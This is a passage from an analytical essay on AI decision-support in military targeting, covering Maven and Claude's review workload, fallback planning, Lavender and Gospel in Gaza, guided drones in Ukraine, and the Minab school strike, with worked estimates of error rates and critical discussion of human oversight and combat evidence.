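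Maven's reported output far exceeds this. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude had raised it to 5,000. Reviewing 5,000 targets for five minutes each would take about 417 hours a day, or 18 officers on duty around the clock. With three on duty, each target would get about 52 seconds. The 5,000 figure doesn't show how many of the targets were new or how many people reviewed them.

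The time available for a decision has always varied. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Much of that time may have been idle waiting, which software could usefully shorten. The danger is that a headquarters also cuts the time spent thinking about the decision.

Shorter reviews catch fewer errors, and more recommendations contain more errors to catch, so the two effects multiply. Suppose that 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, and that reviewers catch 80 per cent of the wrong ones in five minutes but only 40 per cent in 86 seconds:

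288 recommendations: 14.4 wrong × 20% missed ≈ 3 wrong approvals

1,000 recommendations: 50 wrong × 60% missed = 30 wrong approvals

The headquarters handles about three and a half times as many recommendations and approves ten times as many wrong ones. The catch rates are guesses, but a force can measure its own by planting errors and varying the time allowed for review.

A commander whose staff can't keep up has several options. The simplest is to add reviewers, if there are any with the right training. Another is to give some recommendations more time than others. If 200 of the 1,000 recommendations are for strikes near civilians, giving each of those five minutes uses 1,000 of the 1,440 minutes available and leaves 33 seconds for each of the other 800. That may be enough for tasks such as moving a drone, but it isn't enough for a strike. This approach also depends on the software sorting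 the recommendations correctly, since a strike wrongly marked as far from civilians will get only 33 seconds.

The commander can also cap the number of recommendations, which takes some courage because the software will keep finding targets that nobody reviews. The commander should then specify in the orders what happens to those targets. The force loses an opportunity if an unreviewed recommendation expires, but if it goes ahead, the force has given the system authority to act, without acknowledging this or testing the system for that role.

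### Taking the system away

A commander who gives a system a role should expect to lose it at some point, through jamming, a cyberattack, a bad update or a government decision. The loss can be easy to absorb when the equipment is cheap. Speaking of technology that fails at the front, a Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That works when a unit has another drone and a pilot who can fly it, but a headquarters that has reorganized its staff around one platform can't simply stop using it.

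The larger the benefit a force claims for its software, the larger the loss it has to plan for if the software fails. If 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000 without it, as the famous comparison has it, the same 20 people would manage only about 1 per cent of that work during an outage. At the lower ratio of 2.5 to 1, they would still manage 40 per cent, and a commander might cope by dropping the least urgent targets.

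Fallback drills can replace these guesses with measurements. The exercise director cuts off the system mid-shift, without warning, and times how long the staff take to notice, to find the last reliable picture of the battle and to produce a correct target by hand. The drill should sometimes remove only one function, because a partial failure is harder to spot than a blank screen. It should also last well over an hour, because most staffs can cope for that long on what they remember.

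Skills fade between drills, as the Patriot officers' ability to track aircraft did. A headquarters could run one shift in ten without the software, which would also show how well the staff perform unaided. Work would be slower on that shift, so commanders will be tempted to cancel it during a war. New officers are a harder problem than those who learned targeting before Maven and can return to the old method. A lieutenant who has only ever corrected the software's drafts needs to learn that method from the beginning.

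The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed that a unit can lose an AI system for reasons unrelated to the system's error rate. The Pentagon decided to remove Claude, so commanders who had given it a role had to replace it whether or not it was working well.

Replacing a model with a better one can let more errors through at first. Suppose that Claude made ten errors in a set of reports and the staff, who knew its usual errors, caught eight of them. Its replacement makes only eight errors, two familiar and six new. If the staff still catch 80 per cent of the familiar errors but only half of the new ones, an average of 3.4 errors get past them instead of two. If the replacement is planned, rather than forced by a sudden ban, there is time to run both models on the same reports for a few weeks so that the staff can see what the new errors look like.

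The Pentagon's answer to supplier dependence, NSPM-11's rule against unapproved changes by vendors, would protect a unit from a company that changed its mind, but not from a government decision like the one that removed Claude. Crowell & Moring note that the same memorandum requires agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy. That makes another such removal more likely. According to Steckler, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which replaced Anthropic, both faced criticism and resignations after signing contracts without the limits Anthropic had wanted.

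Nichols would run agents on models that units control, which in practice means models they can download and run on their own computers. A supplier could not switch these off, and they would keep working if the link to a distant data centre failed. But the unit would have to maintain them and might have to accept a weaker model, and a superior could still order their removal. Whichever model a unit uses, it can keep its own test cases, log of past errors and written procedure for working without AI.

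## What use in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran proves

"Proven in combat" is one of the most useful claims a military supplier can make. Combat involves a real enemy, real jamming and users with something to lose, which testers struggle to imitate. Armed forces have used AI systems on a large scale under these conditions in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. This use has produced fairly good evidence about narrow tasks, such as steering a drone over its last few hundred metres, but much weaker evidence about choosing whom to attack.

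### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel went to war in Gaza after Hamas, the armed group that ruled the territory, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The Israeli military has publicly described Gospel, a system that proposes buildings as targets. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender, which marks people as potential targets, comes from an investigation that the journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

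By their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked, and judged that it had identified 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then cleared Lavender for wide use, and officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. At its peak, Lavender's list held 37,000 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

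The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts must check independently that each target is lawful. Its defenders describe a procedure in which legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers review the suggested targets, and only a commander can order a strike.

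These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military was describing the software's purpose and the rules for using it, while the officers were describing how they used it. If officers check nothing else, a database that is officially only an aid is used as a target list. Logs of what officers opened before each approval, and for how long, would show which description is more accurate, but the military hasn't published any.

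Many people have combined the two best-known figures:

37,000 people marked × 10% wrong = 3,700 people

If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Random variation in the sample alone makes this figure imprecise. If the staff checked 300 names and found 30 wrong, for example, the 95 per cent confidence range for the error rate would be about 7 to 14 per cent, which would mean roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people were listed by mistake.

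Other doubts are harder to quantify. The length of the list depended on the minimum score the army set, and officers told Abraham that this minimum changed. If the army lowered it after the sample check, the evidence for the added names was weaker, and probably more than 10 per cent of them were wrong. The checkers may also have relied on the same kinds of intelligence as the software, so both could have mistaken someone with a militant's old phone for a militant.

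The sum is not a death toll either, because it doesn't show how many of the 37,000 people the military attacked or how many of their relatives and neighbours died with them. It also doesn't show whether analysts would have been wrong more or less often without Lavender.

The 20 seconds matter mostly because they limit what an officer can find out. Ten officers on eight-hour shifts could get through all 37,000 names in under three days at 20 seconds each, but would need more than five weeks at five minutes each. Checking that a target is male catches only cases where the software has marked a woman. A male relative of a militant, or a man with the same name, would pass.

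Participants in the experiment on Israeli personnel showed no automation bias. This is consistent with the officers' account, because an officer whose orders require no further check can approve a name without trusting the software.

Some commentators have since argued that the outcome in Gaza reflected levels of error and harm that commanders had accepted, more than any failure of the software. If the officers Abraham interviewed are right, their argument is strong. The officers said the army knew about the 10 per cent error rate before it cleared the system, and that in the first weeks it allowed strikes on junior militants that could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. The military replied that it assesses the expected harm of each strike individually.

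An invented example shows how much such an allowance can matter. Suppose an air force attacks 100 marked people at home, ten of them marked by mistake, and each strike also kills three bystanders:

Civilians killed with the list as it is: 10 + (100 × 3) = 310

Civilians killed with a perfect list: 90 × 3 = 270

Correcting every error on the list would prevent 40 of the 310 deaths. The other 270 result from the decision to attack people at home and to accept three bystander deaths in each attack. The software is still relevant to that decision, because a commander can accept a 10 per cent error rate across 37,000 names only if something has produced that many names.

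### Guided drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the AI that has the clearest combat record does a much smaller job. It is terminal guidance, which keeps an attack drone on course for the target that its pilot chose if jamming cuts the radio link. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Taking the middle of each range:

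Without guidance: 1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7 drones per hit

With guidance: 1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.3 drones per hit

A unit could pay five times as much for each guided drone and spend no more per hit. Crews can also see the difference, because they know within minutes whether each drone hit. A crew that flies 20 of each kind should expect about three hits without guidance and 15 with it.

Ukraine has built its purchasing around this feedback. Under a state scheme, drone units earn points for hits they can prove on video and spend them on equipment in Brave1, an online market. Manufacturers get more orders if their products work, and soldiers at the front tell them when products fail. The soldier who told Steckler that his unit stops using whatever goes bad was describing the same process.

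Bondar's ranges are estimates, not results from a controlled trial. The best pilots may have received the guided drones first, or crews may have saved those drones for more valuable targets that were harder to reach. But these differences would have to be very large to explain a fivefold improvement.

The result also applies only to guidance, because a person has already chosen the target. Software that finds targets itself does worse. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets", because the rest are camouflaged. A buyer who heard that "AI drones" hit 75 per cent of the time in Ukraine could easily mistake that figure for the success rate of automatic targeting.

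Feedback from the front also tends to miss rare mistakes. If the guidance software switched to the wrong vehicle once in 500 flights, a crew could fly all winter without seeing it happen. The points scheme can't make up for this, because it rewards hits and gives a crew nothing for rightly sparing a civilian car. A headquarters has the same problem on a larger scale, because it may never find out what was inside a building it destroyed.

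### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Central Command, which ran the American campaign, used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. They say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day.

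"Generate" may overstate what the software did. Albergotti (2026) points out in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that American planners had been compiling lists of fixed Iranian sites for decades. On that account, Claude scanned and summarised documents, and Maven's AI was mostly useful for unknown or moving targets. The New York Times' sources, quoted by Futurism, described a similarly modest role for Claude, which helped to "identify points of interest for military intelligence officers". So for many of the 1,000 targets, the software may only have ranked an entry already on those lists and matched it with a weapon.

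None of the speed figures comes with an error rate. The best published figures on Maven's accuracy are from older Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cited after the war began. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Developers have had time to improve it since, and identifying objects in images is a different task from ranking known sites. Maven's performance in Iran therefore can't be inferred from these figures, but they are a good reason to ask about it.

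The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House claimed every target was a legitimate military one, while journalists documented the destruction of civilian facilities. Critics blamed overreliance on AI. Most of the evidence for and against that charge comes from one strike on the first day of the war.

### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead. A preliminary American military inquiry found the United States responsible, according to The Nightly's *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026). But by June the American government had said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with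 American strikes on a nearby base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces.

The missiles seem to have hit where they were aimed. A fact-finding mission for the United Nations Human Rights Council concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", as reported in The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but news accounts differ on which one. The Korea Times reports "launching indiscriminate attacks", while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports attacking a civilian object. The findings aren't binding, and the American government didn't answer the mission's requests for information.

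The school stood on land that had once been part of a Guard compound. According to satellite images described in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that at least some American intelligence analysts noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database. The Decoder also reports that the military missed a note identifying the school. The record was therefore about ten years out of date when the war started.

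In March, Albergotti's sources concluded from this that AI was not to blame. They thought software might have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search would have found the school. The later Bloomberg investigation, which cites people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, attributes a larger role to Maven. According to EconoTimes's summary of the investigation, the outdated record labelled the site a Guard facility, and Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day. The summary also says that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars now took minutes, and specialists in civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, never assessed the site.

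Both accounts can be right about the label. People made the original error, and the software passed it on to a staff with less time to catch it. The second account's further claim, that the staff trusted the software too much, rests on unnamed people's judgement of their colleagues. These sources may know the facts better than anyone else, but may also prefer to blame a program or a rival office.

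In a third account, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these alerts were built into the Pentagon's own target-development platform. If that is correct, the staff followed a wrong recommendation from one piece of software and dismissed a correct warning from another, or perhaps from the same one. A questionnaire about how much they trusted "the AI" would not have shown this difference. They seem to have accepted the output that let them continue and rejected the output that would have slowed them down, as one would expect of people under pressure to finish a list.

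Officials have also stressed that a person made the decision, telling the New York Times that the bombing was ultimately "human error" regardless of how the site was selected. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call. Bloomberg didn't report otherwise. But a person making the final decision can rely on software to almost any degree, from fully reviewing its output to approving it with a click.

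Witnesses similarly told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. This was apparently the hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Outside witnesses can explain how such a failure might occur, but they can't establish what happened at Minab, because the records are in an inquiry that the Pentagon has not made public.

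Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official told KEYT that the delay since then was because the failures went back years and investigators needed to look further. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date. In early November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what legislators should still ask about AI in targeting and the safeguards for civilians.

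The public therefore doesn't know whether Claude ever processed the school's record, how highly Maven ranked the site, what the reviewers saw on their screens or how long they looked. The hardest question is whether a staff without Maven would have attacked the school anyway. It would have had the same outdated record, and the shortage of civilian-harm specialists came from staffing decisions, not the software. But it might have had more time, and fewer targets on the first day.

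Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software can compare thousands of old entries with public maps overnight, and some targeting experts think such a check would flag anomalies for a person to review. But if CNN's sources are right, the staff already had warnings and proceeded anyway. A new warning will help only if it blocks the strike until someone has responded to it.

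### Faults of a combat record

No one arranged a comparison group in any of these wars. So comparing the Iran campaign's tempo with that of the 2003 war, or Maven's 20 people with that war's 2,000, can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that had changed. The same problem affects evidence against AI. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), examined Somalia, where American forces began using Maven's algorithms in December 2017. It found no evidence that the algorithms reduced harm to civilians, and its headline says that harm increased. But the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, which could have increased the harm on its own. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the algorithms from that of the looser rules.

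Many errors never enter the record. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the compound that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, Barakat, said the three people inside were farm labourers going home from an olive press. Two died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. A tally of Maven's performance could count this strike as a success, because the software found a vehicle that people had missed. If Barakat is right, the strike hit civilians, which is one of the worst kinds of failure. The school at Minab became known because so many children died there, but a mistaken strike on an empty warehouse would probably not appear in anyone's statistics.

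One confirmed error among 1,000 targets therefore shows only that there was at least one error, not that the error rate was 0.1 per cent. To estimate the rate, someone would have to pick perhaps 100 of the targets at random and find out what had been at each.

The people who chose the targets often judge the results too. Israeli intelligence staff judged the sample used to approve Lavender, and the Pentagon is investigating its own strike. They have intelligence that outsiders lack, so excluding them would make the assessment worse. But they also have reasons to resolve doubtful cases in their own favour. In a sample of 300, counting 20 doubtful cases as correct rather than as errors would reduce an error rate of 16.7 per cent to 10 per cent.

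Speed is the easiest thing to measure, so people often use it to judge effectiveness. But a headquarters that handles more targets with the same reviewers also approves more wrong ones, as in the review-budget example. Whether the extra speed is an improvement depends on the value of the additional correct targets. If they were launchers about to fire, the gain could be large. If they were empty barracks that the staff had earlier left at the bottom of the list, the force has used up missiles and killed more civilians for very little gain. The counts of 1,000 targets and 13,000 strikes in Iran can't settle this, because they don't measure what the campaign achieved.

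The label "proven in combat" also leaves out the systems that failed. If 20 companies send prototypes to the front and three are still in use after the winter, all three can advertise their combat record. Continued use is evidence that a system works when units were free to drop it, as in Ukraine. It is weaker evidence when a headquarters has ordered everyone to use the system, since units will then keep using it whether or not it works.

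### What exercises can't reproduce

Officers who prefer combat evidence argue, with good reason, that an exercise can't reproduce war. Soldiers who play the enemy don't die or lose friends when their decoys fail, and they share the habits and training of the army they are trying to fool. Exercises also end before boredom or exhaustion has had much effect. So a system can pass every trial in Nevada and still fail in its first week against a Russian jamming unit with years of experience.

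This argument strongly supports using evidence from combat, but it does little to justify accepting that evidence without a comparison. A force at war can still keep logs and allocate equipment by lot. New equipment rarely arrives for everyone at once, so somebody already decides who gets it first. A force with ten brigades and enough classifiers for five could choose the first five at random, equip the rest three months later, and compare the two groups in the meantime. Random choice would deprive a brigade of equipment it would otherwise have had only where a commander has good reason to think that brigade needs it more.

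The force could also apply the monthly check of 50 random cases to its strikes, with reviewers from outside the targeting staff. They should add a sample of the targets that staff rejected, to learn whether the staff's doubts were justified. Sometimes the reviewers won't be able to reach an answer, because a satellite can show that a roof has collapsed but not who was under it. The force would still learn more from 50 cases with ten marked "unknown" than from a count of strikes.

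Exercises are still better for counting what the software missed, but war shows what happens when the enemy changes its methods. A force that discovers a new decoy at the front can build copies, add them to its next operational test and measure how often the classifier mistakes them for real targets.

### Lawful strikes in greater numbers

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that decision-support systems could widen the destruction of war even if they made no errors and broke no laws.

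International humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, prohibits some attacks, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, and permits others. It doesn't oblige an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have usually attacked far fewer, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they couldn't find and process more. Shereshevsky and Shany call this the principle of restraint, and they argue that software weakens it by removing the limit on how many targets an army can find and process. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year.

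Better accuracy doesn't answer this argument. Suppose software halves the average number of civilians killed in each strike from two to one, and the army then carries out 1,000 strikes instead of 100. Civilian deaths rise from 200 to 1,000. Each strike may be lawful, and a lawyer who reviews all 1,000 correctly would then have no reason to stop any of them, because the law of proportionality compares the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage of one attack at a time.

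Shereshevsky and Shany consider tightening that rule. The law could presume that a strike assisted by such software is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or could permit such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define, and that the rule might encourage defenders to hide more of their forces among civilians. Another difficulty is that when every headquarters runs on a platform like Maven, software assists almost every strike, and an army could try to avoid the threshold by saying that the AI had only drawn the map.

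The argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky says, and it may overstate what software changes. In a city war between bitter enemies, a state might pursue widespread destruction even without the software, up to the limit of what its people could manage. Russian forces destroyed much of Grozny, the Chechen capital, in the winter of 1999–2000 without any such system. An army short of precise targets may shell whole districts instead of holding its fire. In that case, taking away the software could make things worse for civilians.

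Which of these happens probably depends on whether an army runs out of bombs or targets first. If it runs out of targets first, a longer list leads directly to more strikes. Otherwise, a longer list changes which places the army hits but not how many. In Gaza, Israel seems to have been short of targets, at least in the past. In December 2023 The Guardian reported that the Israeli air force had repeatedly run out of targets in earlier operations there, and that the military had set up a target division to fix this. This supports Shereshevsky and Shany's mechanism, but it can't show how much of Gaza would have survived without Gospel and Lavender. Israel's aims after 7 October were also far wider than in those earlier operations, and a government that wanted more targets could have assigned more analysts to find them.
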